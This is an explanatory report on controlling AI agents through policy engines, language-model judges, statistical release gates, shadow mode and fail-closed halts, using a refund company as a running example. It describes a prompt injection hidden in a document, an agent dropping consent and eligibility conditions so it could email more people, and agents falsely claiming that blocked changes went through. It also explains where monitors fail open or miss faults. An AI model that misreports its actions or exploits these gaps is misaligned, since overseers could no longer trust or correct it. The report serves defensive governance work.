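There are three conformance levels. Baseline covers the policy engine and its records, and requires every tool call to pass through the engine before the call runs. Standard adds requirements for agents' identities and their connections to tools. For example, an agent can't delegate more authority than it has. Advanced adds isolation between privilege levels and requires secure hardware for the keys agents use to sign their messages. Organisations run the tests themselves and submit the results with details of at least one deployment, which may be only an evaluation. Microsoft lists four implementations by other organisations and marks one as in production.

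A pass is good evidence about the engine. It shows that, in the test cases, the engine intercepted calls, gave repeatable decisions and denied a call when its own evaluation failed. It also shows that each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.

Passing a check doesn't show that the company has written the right rules. If somebody sets the refund limit to $1,000 instead of $100, the engine will allow every $900 refund and record it accurately. The May draft requires an engine with no policy loaded to allow every action. Microsoft warns that a developer who forgets to load the policy files may see "governed" on the dashboard while no rule is in force. Strict mode prevents this by denying every action that no rule permits.

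The tests also don't prove that the agent acts correctly within the rules. Agent 4 could refund the wrong order for $60, or tell a customer something false in a message that it has permission to send. The toolkit's records might not show that a payment failed, because they contain only what the agent attempted and what the engine decided. Microsoft presents a conformance claim as the way to prove that an agent was governed. At most, the claim can support the conclusion that the engine applied whatever rules it had to the actions that went through it.

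### A language model as judge

A fixed rule can check only the fields its author anticipated, so it can't readily determine whether a user wanted the email an agent is about to send. Google's semantic governance policies use a language model to judge such questions. The policies are in preview, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*.

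Google Cloud's *Overview* describes a gateway that receives the response from the agent's model before the agent does. If the response proposes a tool call, the gateway sends that call to the judge, along with the conversation, the list of tools and the organisation's rules in plain English. The judge decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. A denial message replaces the call unless both answers are yes.

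In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. A policy restricts unreleased quarterly results to the company's own email addresses, so the judge allows an email to the financial controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A simple permission rule could have prevented this deletion only by banning all deletions, including those that users want.

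The drawback is that the judge's answers may differ between runs. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat acknowledges this in the Help Net Security report and recommends reviewing verdicts in a dry run, which evaluates calls without blocking them, before enforcing any. An auditor who replays a call may therefore get a different verdict from the one on record. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic for this reason. In their model, a judge's opinion would be another step in the agent's path that a deterministic policy could take into account.

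If a judge wrongly blocked even 1% of valid calls, it would block 40 valid actions a day at the refund company. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites the WebGuard benchmark, in which leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions. Newer models may do better, but a company would need to test them on its own cases.

The judge also bases its decisions only on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so a fact such as the date of an earnings release has to be in the instructions. It doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model generates them, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. It also requires owners to deploy their agents with a connection to the gateway.

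Google also uses a refund limit as an example, with a plain-English rule against automated refunds above $75. This is a poor use of a judge because comparing two numbers takes no interpretation. Microsoft says a fixed rule takes under 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate, which is less than half a second for all of the refund company's 4,000 daily actions. The company would do better to keep its limit in a fixed rule and ask the judge whether the customer requested a refund at all. Google recommends combining the two in this way. Wording also matters, and Google Cloud advises stating exact limits, avoiding phrases such as "try to avoid" and making sure that rules for the agent don't contradict rules for a single tool.

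### Which rules suit this kind of check

Koch proposes four conditions for enforcing a rule at the moment of action. The event must be visible before it happens, the rule must be determinate, the interruption must be tolerable, and a later review would have to be too late. These are rules of thumb from a paper on method, which applies them to an invented purchasing agent but doesn't test them in an experiment.

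The $100 refund limit meets all four. The amount is in the tool call before any money moves, and checking whether it exceeds $100 requires no judgment. A customer with a broken coffee machine can wait 25 minutes. The company may struggle to get the money back once it has reached the customer's card.

The rule "Treat customers fairly" meets none of these conditions. The worst unfairness may be a refund that the agent never proposes, which leaves no payment call to intercept. Staff could also disagree about whether a loyal customer deserves more leniency than a new one. If a person had to judge the fairness of every reply before it went out, staff would soon fall behind. Later review is usually soon enough, since the company can still apologise and pay next week. It may even be the only way to find the problem. For example, no single case would show that agents refund 80% of complaints from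 one region and 60% of similar complaints from another.

Koch reaches a similar conclusion for the purchasing agent. A gate can hold any purchase above €5,000 for approval, but fair ranking of suppliers depends on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

A language-model judge can apply vaguer rules, but it still can't examine a refund that nobody proposed. Alternatively, the company could turn part of fairness into a fixed rule, such as a ban on using a customer's postcode to decide a refund. Koch warns that this can narrow a broad requirement into a misleading one. For example, an agent could obey the postcode rule and still treat customers unfairly.

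### Experiments with instructions and enforced controls

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) measured how much enforcement adds to a written instruction. The study simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, whose agent, running on DeepSeek's chat model, had to email quarterly performance updates to clients. Of 415 invented contact records, only 14 were for existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing.

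One version of the prompt stated these three conditions in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. In both versions, a simulated manager complained up to six times that too few people had received the email, but never named a new group or gave permission to include one. Each version ran 15 times.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs with the vague prompt, but in only 4 of 15 when one clear sentence in the prompt stated the conditions. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 instead of 4, which matches the result with only three complaints.) With the vague prompt, the agent emailed as many as 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent on record.

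The searches looked worse than the emails. In all 15 runs, the agent ran at least one search that dropped a condition, even though the conditions were in its prompt, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts. Which condition it dropped depended on the firm's records. With 14 eligible contacts, it dropped investor classification, which raised the pool to 94, and kept consent, although dropping consent would have raised the pool to 140. In a version of the data with only 8 eligible contacts, dropping classification would have raised the pool to 19 and dropping consent to 140, and the agent dropped consent in every run. Someone who reviewed only the emails would have missed the violation, because each email was accurate and well written but went to people who should not have received it.

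Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague version: a statement of the authorised purpose in every turn, a search tool that blocked queries outside that purpose, a log, and a check before each email. No ineligible person received an email in any of 15 runs, and all 14 eligible people received one in 13 of the runs.

In another 15 runs, the agent had only the log and the check before each email. It tried to send 2 to 12 forbidden emails per run, and the check blocked them all. But the agent had to learn the rule by having its emails blocked. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, which added clear instructions and a restricted search tool. In two of the 15 runs, the agent reached nobody.

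Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, but the published comparison supports this only for the check before each email, because no set of runs used the restricted search tool or the repeated statement of purpose without that check. The study covers one simulated task and, apart from two GPT-4o runs that failed in the same way, one model. Voroshilov designed the controls, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

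Microsoft reportedly found a similar contrast in internal security tests. Agents with only written safety instructions violated policy in 26.67% of cases, while agents under Microsoft's toolkit committed no violations, according to *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a blog post by the vendor PolicyLayer. PolicyLayer considers the argument settled, but Microsoft was testing its own product, and a fixed rule will always stop a violation its author anticipated, as long as the gate receives the right data.

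Other tests show smaller gains. Koch cites *ToolSafe*, in which checks on each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by roughly 10%. The gate that Yu and colleagues tested also let some violations through, and Im's gates, which lacked key facts about each case, made no significant difference. The refund company can expect its gate to stop every unapproved refund above $100 only if the policy engine receives the correct amount and approval.

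## How a gate turns test results into a decision

When agent 4 proposed a $180 refund, the policy engine only had to compare that amount with a limit. A gate for a whole new version has a harder task. Suppose the refund company rewrites its agents' prompt so that they ask customers fewer questions. Before the new prompt goes live, staff run an agent with it on several hundred test complaints, and a program grades each run. The gate has to turn a mix of passes and failures into a decision on whether to release the prompt, even though rerunning the same tests would give slightly different results.

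Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after a change, defines such a gate as a function:

$$G(V_1, \dots, V_m, C) \rightarrow \{\text{deploy}, \text{block}, \text{manual}\}$$

Each $V$ is the verdict on one test scenario, such as a broken coffee machine or a parcel that never arrived. $C$ is coverage, or how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests exercised. The gate blocks the version if any scenario fails. It deploys the version if every scenario passes and coverage reaches a set minimum, and a person decides in all other cases.

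Staff should set the rule and its thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise, a team that wants to release a version that scored 84% can persuade itself that 84% is enough.

### Why an inconclusive result needs its own outcome

Suppose the company requires an agent to handle at least 85% of broken-appliance complaints correctly. Results vary between runs, so Bhardwaj repeats the scenario and calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed pass rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true long-run rate in about 95% of such tests. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above 85%, fails if the whole interval is below 85%, and is inconclusive if the interval includes values on both sides.

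An agent that passes 90% of its runs can therefore get different verdicts depending on the number of runs. The range starts at about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

With 50 runs, the rule passes an agent that succeeds 48 times or more, fails one that succeeds 37 times or fewer, and leaves anything in between undecided. A gate with only two outcomes would need a single cutoff in that range, such as 43 successes. The table compares the two designs for a version that is good enough and one that isn't.

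| True long-run pass rate | Two outcomes, with the line at 43 of 50 | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Deploys 88% of the time, blocks 12% | Deploys 11%, manual review 89%, blocks 0.1% |
| 80% | Deploys 19% of the time, blocks 81% | Deploys 0.1%, manual review 81%, blocks 19% |

The two-outcome gate releases the inadequate version about one time in five, and its output doesn't distinguish a lucky pass from a secure one. The three-outcome gate almost never releases that version, but after 50 runs it leaves most decisions to people. More runs help, and after 200 it deploys the better version 56% of the time.

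Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the version, because a team may reasonably accept some uncertainty under supervision. That person can read the failed runs or order more tests. AgentAssay gives this manual-review outcome its own exit code. Release software treats that code as a failure by default, but a team can change it to a warning, and then an inconclusive version could go live without anyone reviewing it.

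If an engineer keeps adding runs and recalculating the range until it clears 85%, each recalculation is another chance to pass by luck. A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping limits in advance and updating the evidence after every run. It also needs fewer runs. A fixed-sample test needs about 100 runs to tell a 90% version from an 80% version with a 5% risk of rejecting the better one and a 10% risk of accepting the worse, while a sequential test needs about 54 on average. Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, 78%, from experiments with five models on three scenarios.

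### How many clean runs support a claim

A pass rate of 85% may do for helpful answers, but not for forbidden refunds. Suppose the company wants to claim that the new version proposes a forbidden refund in fewer than 1% of complaints. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs enough clean runs that a version with a 1% violation rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

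$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So it takes 299 clean runs, as in the earlier example of testing each agent every morning. For other small rates, the number of clean runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate, so a claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000.

Small test suites can't support such claims. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in typical release pipelines, a number meant to detect quality drops of 15 percentage points or more. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 9.5%.

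Requiring a spotless record also blocks good versions. A version that breaks the rule once in 1,000 complaints is ten times better than the company requires, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs. The company can keep the same protection and block fewer good versions if it runs more tests and allows for a little bad luck:

| Runs | Violations the gate tolerates | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
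|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The company must choose its row before testing. If it starts with 299 runs, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473, the real chance of passing a bad version rises above 5%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the test complaints resemble those from real customers. Running 20 complaints 15 times each gives 300 runs, but they support a claim only about those 20 complaints. If the grader misses one violation in five, the company needs 373 clean runs instead of 299.

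Cost depends heavily on the task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 299 runs would cost about $1,500 to $4,500. The 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, and at that rate 299 runs would cost about $9.

Bhardwaj also tries to learn more from each run by recording which tools the agent called, how many steps it took and what the run cost. In the experiments, comparing these patterns detected changes 86% of the time where counting passes and failures detected none. But a changed pattern isn't necessarily a fault, so the comparison is better used to trigger a warning than to block. The rewritten refund prompt, for example, should change the pattern because it is meant to make agents ask fewer questions.

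### How many checks may block

Suppose the company puts 20 independent checks in front of each release, and each has a 1% chance of failing a sound version by bad luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

If the company releases twice a week, it will block a sound version about once every three weeks. This would happen less often if the checks tended to fail on the same runs.

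One remedy is to make each check harder to fail. If each of 20 checks has a 0.25% chance of failing falsely, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Bhardwaj uses a refinement, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the result with the strongest evidence of a fault and relaxes it step by step for the others. Stricter checks are less sensitive for the same number of runs. Lowering each check's false-failure rate from 1% to 0.25% takes about 28% more runs to keep a 90% chance of catching a fault of the same size.

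The company could also repeat a failed check and block only if it fails again. This would cut false blocks to about 0.2%, but a check that catches a particular fault half the time would then catch it only a quarter of the time.

The simplest remedy is to let fewer checks block. With five blocking checks at 1% each, the overall chance of a false block is again about 5%, and the other 15 can issue warnings instead. Fingerprint comparisons and the mock $101 refund don't fail by chance, so they can block without raising that figure. A noisy check, such as a language model's rating of the agent's tone, should block only if a missed fault would do more harm than the stoppages from false blocks.

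### Hard rules and soft scores

A gate also has to combine results that measure different things. Results that can reasonably offset each other are soft scores, and may go into a weighted average. For example, the company might accept slightly slower replies if they were clearer. A hard rule is a requirement whose failure no other result can offset. Payments to the wrong card would be unacceptable however fast or clear the replies were.

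Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a release gate that uses both. The software scores an application from 0 to 1 on task completion, policy compliance, faithfulness to its sources, retrieval of the right documents, cost and response time, then adds the scores with published weights. In the weighting that favours fast service, policy compliance counts for 0.15. An application that broke policy every time but was perfect otherwise would score

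$$0.15 \times 0 + 0.85 \times 1 = 0.85.$$

Even the weighting that emphasizes risk most would give it 0.75. Maiorano therefore also makes policy compliance a hard rule, so a version that fails it can't pass, however high its total score.

Missing results can inflate the score, because the harness leaves them out and rescales the remaining weights. If the policy test crashed, the same application would score a perfect 1.00. The harness lists missing results beside the score, but a gate that read only the score would fail open.

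*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant that was tested before its launch. In the first run, the assistant scored 100% for completing tasks, 100% for keeping track of the conversation and 97% for safety, but only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. The four scores average 87%, so a gate that required an average of 85% would have passed the build. Maiorano's gate rejected it because citations had a separate minimum of 80%.

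An overall coverage score can hide a gap in the same way. AgentAssay combines five measures of coverage into a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them is zero. But if the refund company's tests look up orders and send messages without paying a refund, they still use two of the three tools, so tool coverage is two-thirds. With perfect scores on the other four measures, overall coverage is 92%. The company should require tests of the payment tool regardless of the overall score.

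Precedence matters for single actions too. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a policy engine that can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. A denial outranks a review, and a review outranks permission, regardless of the order of the rules. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the complete engine allowed nothing that it should have stopped. Without precedence for denials, it wrongly allowed 21% of the cases. The correct answers came from the same kind of rules that the engine applies, so the test shows the effect of precedence but provides little evidence of how the engine would handle unforeseen cases.

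A hard rule can allow some violations in testing. "Fewer than 1% forbidden refunds, with 95% confidence" can be a hard rule if a good politeness score can't make up for failing it. The company might deploy a version only if it meets every hard rule and its weighted soft score is at least 0.8. Each hard rule based on a noisy test adds to the number of false blocks, so the list of hard rules should be short.

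### Tests of the gates themselves

To test the harness, Maiorano damaged the prompt of a GPT-4.1 application that sorts support tickets. One change removed important safety instructions and the other skewed the sorting. Each damaged version processed 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset. The gate compared the results with those of the undamaged prompt and blocked both versions on both datasets.

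The versions without safety instructions were easy to catch because their policy pass rates fell from 97% and 93% to zero. But in the customer-support data, the share of correctly sorted tickets rose from 28% to 35%, so a gate that checked only sorting accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

The milder damage is harder to interpret. In the IT data, the policy pass rate fell from 93.3% to 91.5%, a difference of about one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance. Maiorano reports no harmless change as a control, so the test can't show whether the gate would also have blocked a sound revision. Maiorano separately tested an ordinary rewrite of the same prompt, which lowered the policy pass rate by about eight points in both datasets. That drop is as large as the one from the skewed sorting in the customer-support data, but Maiorano reports no gate decision for the rewrite.

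The self-testing study followed the marketing assistant through development instead of planting faults in it. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a staging environment, a copy of the system that outside customers don't use. It went through 38 test runs in four weeks as its developers produced more than 20 internal releases, and the test set grew from 59 to 133 questions. Maiorano's gate could promote a build, hold it for a person to examine, or roll it back if any result was far below its minimum. It rolled back the first two runs, promoted the other 36 and held none. Both rejected runs had a 50% citation rate, and the gate would have promoted them without the citation rule.

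No one independently judged whether those two builds were bad and the other 36 good, so the study provides no rate of missed faults or false blocks. The closest evidence comes from 60 individual answers, of which the automated checks had accepted 40 and rejected 20. Two people who didn't know these verdicts agreed with them in 67% and 63% of cases. After allowing for chance, the first person's agreement was weak and the second's was no better than guessing. This is partly because 16 of the rejected answers were too slow, which a reader can't tell from the text. But a language model that also judged the answers rejected nine of the 40 accepted ones, for faults that included invented product features. The citation check looks for signs of a source but doesn't test whether the source supports the claim.

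A gate's code can also be wrong. Maiorano's published pseudocode treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so it would roll back a build for responding too quickly. The staging gate evidently worked differently, because it promoted several builds that the pseudocode would have rolled back for this reason.

Kong and Cao (2026) tested a gate's code directly in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*. Their system uses a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to rate the repetition on a web page and cite page elements as evidence. The gate releases the ratings only if they pass every check. For example, at least 95% of the outputs must have the required format, at least 90% of the citations must match real page elements, and the ratings must rise when the page becomes more repetitive.

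A gate that tests only for consistency can pass a model that copies from the example in its prompt. In one experiment, a small model copied the example's pattern of numbers in all 77 outputs, whatever the page looked like. When the experimenters repeated seven requests with randomness switched off, the answers were identical each time.

To test the gate, Kong and Cao prepared 32 panels, each containing 21 mock model outputs about seven pages. Sixteen panels were valid, and the other 16 had faults such as cut-off text, reversed ratings or citations of elements that didn't exist. The gate released all the valid panels and withheld all the invalid ones. A simpler gate that checked only the format released 12 of the invalid panels.

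An audit then found that the code checked only the accuracy of all citations pooled together, although the specification required two to four citations in every output. Kong and Cao built eight more invalid panels, in which some outputs had too few citations, too many or none. The gate released all eight because every citation present was correct, which kept the pooled accuracy at 100%. Once the code checked each output separately, the gate withheld all eight and still released eight new valid panels.

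These results don't support an estimate of the production error rate, and Kong and Cao don't infer one. People can plant only the faults they think of, and the eight panels show how easily they can overlook a whole category. The samples are also small. Even if the first 16 invalid panels were a random sample of real faults, catching all of them would be compatible with missing up to 17% of such faults. For the four damaged prompts in the harness test, the figure is 53%. Kong and Cao's experiments didn't include real websites or human raters, and neither of the two models they tested met the gate's requirements.

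Testing a gate with planted faults also doesn't show how often real versions are faulty. Suppose a gate catches 95% of faulty versions and wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones. If half of all versions are faulty, 5% of its blocks are mistakes, but if only one version in 20 is faulty, half of its blocks are mistakes. An organisation can learn how often its own versions are faulty only by running the gate on its own work.

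### From observation to enforcement

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose introducing a gate for agents' actions in four stages. At first, the gate only records the actions. In the next stage, often called shadow mode, it also works out what it would have decided, and reviewers examine the cases where its decision differs from existing practice. It then enforces clear permissions and prohibitions for well-understood actions, while unclear cases still go to a person. Broad enforcement comes last, once the team understands how the rules change decisions, how much review they cause and how to handle incidents. Their experiments didn't test this recommendation.

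Their results do show what a shadow period might reveal. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and agreed that 80 of the actions could go ahead without review. The policy engine allowed nothing that the two people would have stopped, but it sent 30 of those 80 actions to a person. At that rate, unnecessary review requests could fill the reviewers' day. In shadow mode, the team could find and narrow the rules responsible before anyone had to wait for a review.

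*Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog about the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a faster schedule. It applies to checks that run on a developer's computer when the developer saves a change to the shared code, before any agent acts. In the first week, the checks only warn. In the second, an invalid policy file blocks the change. All the checks block from the third week, and in the fourth the team removes the option of returning to warnings. The argument for starting with warnings is that developers can see what the checks would catch without having their work interrupted, and come to trust the checks before they can block changes.

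Advisory mode also lets known violations continue. mosiddi gives the example of a typo in a policy file that silently disables every rule that denies an action, leaving the agent unprotected until someone notices. In the first week of the schedule, the check would only print a warning, and the file would go through unless a later check stopped it. Suppose a payment gate at the refund company runs in shadow mode and flags three unapproved $150 refunds a day. Over four weeks, the company would lose $12,600 to violations the gate had flagged.

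The two positions fit different checks. A fixed limit on refunds rarely misfires if its data are correct, and refunded money may be hard to recover, so the company has little reason to wait before blocking. It can test the rule on last month's records in an afternoon and start blocking the next day. A language model that judges whether a customer asked for a refund may misfire often, and nobody knows how often until it has judged real cases.

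The length of the shadow period should depend on the number of relevant cases. To claim with 95% confidence that the judge would wrongly block fewer than 1% of valid refunds, the company needs 299 valid refunds in a row that the judge would have allowed. At ten such refunds a day, that takes 30 days, longer than Microsoft's whole schedule. Somebody also has to examine the flagged cases during that time, because a warning that nobody reads doesn't stop a violation or improve a rule.

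Shadow mode can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because it doesn't refuse anything. In tests by Sadon and colleagues, the most common violation was falsely claiming that a refused change had gone through. Such claims would appear only once the gate started to block, which is a good reason to begin with one or two of the company's 12 agents.

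## When a failed check must halt the system

When agent 4 proposed the $180 refund, the gate held that one payment and the agent went on to its next customer. A failed check can also stop the agent, every agent on the same version, or the whole refund service. The halt has to be wide enough to stop the damage, but stopping too much also does harm. How much to stop depends first on what went wrong, because a check can fail even when the agent has done nothing forbidden.

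### Three events behind a failed check

A failed check may mean that the agent broke a rule, that the check could not run, or that it ran and gave the wrong answer.

A broken rule justifies stopping the action if there is still time. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, distinguish denial before an action from denial after it. A check that runs after the payment tool can withhold the result from the agent, but the payment has already gone through. They also separate hard violations, which breach the agent's contract at once, from soft ones, which the agent may still correct within a set number of steps, so only a hard violation justifies an immediate halt.

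A check that couldn't run gives no evidence about whether the agent complied. If the policy engine is offline when agent 4 proposes a $40 refund, the outage probably has no bearing on whether the refund is valid. The company still has to decide whether to pay it, but it shouldn't record a violation. Bhardwaj and colleagues record such actions as "unevaluated" and exclude them from their statistics. Suppose the engine is unreachable for 400 of the day's 4,000 actions and finds 36 violations among the other 3,600. The violation rate is 1%. Counting the 400 as compliant would lower it to 0.9%, and counting them as violations would raise it to 10.9%, which might trigger a halt by itself.

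Wrong answers from a check are the hardest failures to recognise, because a false alarm looks just like a real violation. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an error of this kind in an earlier version of their own software. Two parts stored the same facts in different formats, so a rule about personal data worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false when the software measured compliance. Once staff confirm a false alarm, they should release the halt and repair the check. If the check missed a violation, they should review whatever else it passed, and halt the system if the fault is still present.

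### The argument for failing closed

Failing closed when a check gives no result makes sense if the unchecked action might be unacceptable, waiting is safe, and somebody will resolve the block. All three conditions hold for agent 4's refund. The payment might go to a fraudster, the customer can wait half an hour, and an engineer is on duty to restart the policy engine.

The first premise is true of only some actions. An unchecked payment may be unacceptable, but an unchecked order lookup rarely is. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a prototype governance system that separates actions by risk. If a safety check exceeds its time limit, the system blocks a high-risk action and opens a priority case for audit. It may allow a lower-risk action, but must log it and escalate. The premise is stronger when someone could cause the outage on purpose. If payments fail open, a fraudster who can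 overload the policy engine gets refunds through while the engine is down.

Making an agent wait when a check fails isn't always safe. Suppose an agent is moving a company's orders to a new database. It has directed new orders there and copied 60% of the old ones when the policy engine goes offline. If the gate blocks the next call, the records stay split between two databases, and an agent that searches only one may refund an order twice. In a hospital, an agent that forwards urgent laboratory results might do more harm by waiting ten minutes than by taking an unchecked step. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a governance layer for robots that fails closed by default, and acknowledge that this could cause failures in time-critical work.

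In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) defend strictness by arguing that blocking too little is worse than blocking too much. Blocking too much is disruptive, but a person can review the action and release it. Blocking too little causes little disruption at first, but the harm can't be undone. The argument works for refunds but fails for the laboratory result, because the patient's ten-minute delay can't be undone either. Their design also fits poorly with the argument. One component learns how strict to be from a table of rewards that deducts two points for a false alarm but only one for a missed anomaly, so the component would learn to accept some misses in order to avoid false alarms.

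The third premise can fail when the repair needs approval from the broken check. A well-studied example is Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, admission control intercepts requests to create, update or delete anything in the cluster, and can send them to webhooks, separate services that modify or validate them. If a webhook is unreachable, times out or returns an error, its failure setting determines whether the request is rejected ("Fail") or admitted ("Ignore"). abd-ulbasit, in *Admission webhooks*, calls this the most consequential setting, because under "Fail" a broken webhook causes an outage.

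Open Policy Agent's *Failing closed* warns users of its Gatekeeper webhook about "admission deadlock", a state in which the cluster can no longer repair itself. For example, the cluster may need a new machine to run the webhook but can't add one until the webhook approves it.

Practice varies accordingly. Kubernetes defaults to "Fail", according to the slides for *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*. But version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running applications to match demand, registers its webhooks with "Ignore". KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* tells users who always need validation to change the setting. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends that webhooks covering all resources fail open, with monitoring to find violations that got in. Failing open is reasonable for a misconfigured application that somebody can remove later, but not for a payment.

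A narrower remedy is to exempt whatever the repair depends on. The webhook in the slides' example doesn't apply to the part of the cluster that holds system components. The refund company could likewise let its engineers restart the policy engine through a separate, logged route that bypasses the engine.

### How a policy check took down Google Cloud

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 showed how far the effects of a failed check can spread, though it involved ordinary cloud software and no AI agents. Most requests to Google's services depend on its Service Control system, which authorises them and enforces customers' quotas. Engineers had deployed a new feature in Service Control on 29 May, according to Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System*.

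The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of what followed. At about 10:45 Pacific time, somebody added a policy change with unintended blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it ran code that had no error handling, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had rolled the code out region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a policy change triggered it, so it never ran during the gradual rollout. Google said a feature flag, which lets engineers switch on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault in staging (ITPro, *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*).

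Dozens of services went down, some for up to seven hours, because the check they depended on could not run. No request had broken a rule. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that streaming sessions and rented machines that were already running were not directly affected. They had passed their checks earlier and didn't need new ones to continue.

The outage also hampered the response. Google's incident-reporting website was down, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began, and some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. According to the copy of the report that Ventrata, a customer, posted on its status page, Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions from one another and make them fail open, so that requests could continue if a check failed.

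Failing open suits quotas, since a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour costs Google little. It would be dangerous for authorisation, where the unchecked request may come from an intruder. Isolating the functions lets each have its own failure rule. A company that puts its refund limit, message checks and lookup permissions in one policy engine should likewise choose a failure rule for each, and avoid loading a new policy file into all 12 agents at once.

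### When a halt is worth its cost

Once a check has failed, the choice can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability of a real violation given the failed check, $L$ the loss that a halt would prevent, and $C$ the cost of halting. The organisation should halt if

$$p \times L > C.$$

Suppose that once a week a language model reviews a sample of refunds to see whether the agents have begun to accept forged photographs of damage. The agents have this fault in 1% of weeks. The check detects it 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without it. In 10,000 weekly checks, the fault would be present 100 times and the check would catch 90 of those cases. It would also raise 495 false alarms in the 9,900 sound weeks. A failed check therefore means a real fault with probability

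$$p = \frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15.4\%.$$

As with release gates, most alarms are false when real faults are rare. If the fault is real, forged claims will cost the company another $200,000 before the next audit finds it. Since the chance that the fault is real is 15.4%, a halt would prevent an expected loss of about $30,800. That justifies a halt that costs $10,000 but not one that costs $50,000.

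More evidence can change the answer. The table assumes that a second check is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently.

| Evidence | Probability of a real fault | Expected loss a halt would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The check could not run | 1% | $2,000 |
| One check failed | 15% | $30,800 |
| One failed, then a second passed | 2% | $3,800 |
| Two checks failed | 77% | $153,200 |

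Even the $50,000 halt is worthwhile after two failures, but neither halt is worthwhile after a failure and a pass. If the second check takes only an hour, the company can run it before deciding whether to order the expensive halt, and hold large refunds in the meantime. But the second check adds little if it runs the same model on the same photographs, since the model will probably make the same mistake.

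A missing result seldom justifies a wide halt, as the first row shows. Without a result, the company knows only the usual rate of faults, and $2,000 is less than the cost of even the cheaper halt. Holding a single payment may cost a few cents, so failing closed can still be right for that payment. The 1% applies only if the outage is unrelated to the fault. If an attacker may have caused the outage, the probability is higher.

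The loss in this rule includes only what a halt can still prevent, so it excludes money that fraudsters have already received. The cost has to include any harm from stopping halfway, as in the database migration. Few organisations know their base rate to within a factor of two, but they can calculate how likely a real fault must be for a halt to be worthwhile. The probability must exceed 5% for the $10,000 halt and 25% for the $50,000 halt. Managers can debate whether a fault is more likely than that without agreeing on an exact figure. Where someone could die, a fixed limit on the acceptable risk is more appropriate than putting a price on the loss.

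### How much to stop

A halt should cover everything that shares the suspected cause. For an unapproved $180 refund, that means stopping the refund. Agent 7's edited prompt affected only agent 7, so only agent 7 stayed idle. A flaw in the model or in the approved prompt affects every agent on that version, and an error in the shared policy file affects the whole fleet.

Stopping a single action usually has little downside. Reddy and colleagues found on a benchmark that it can even increase the number of completed tasks, because it prevents database changes that would make a task impossible to finish.

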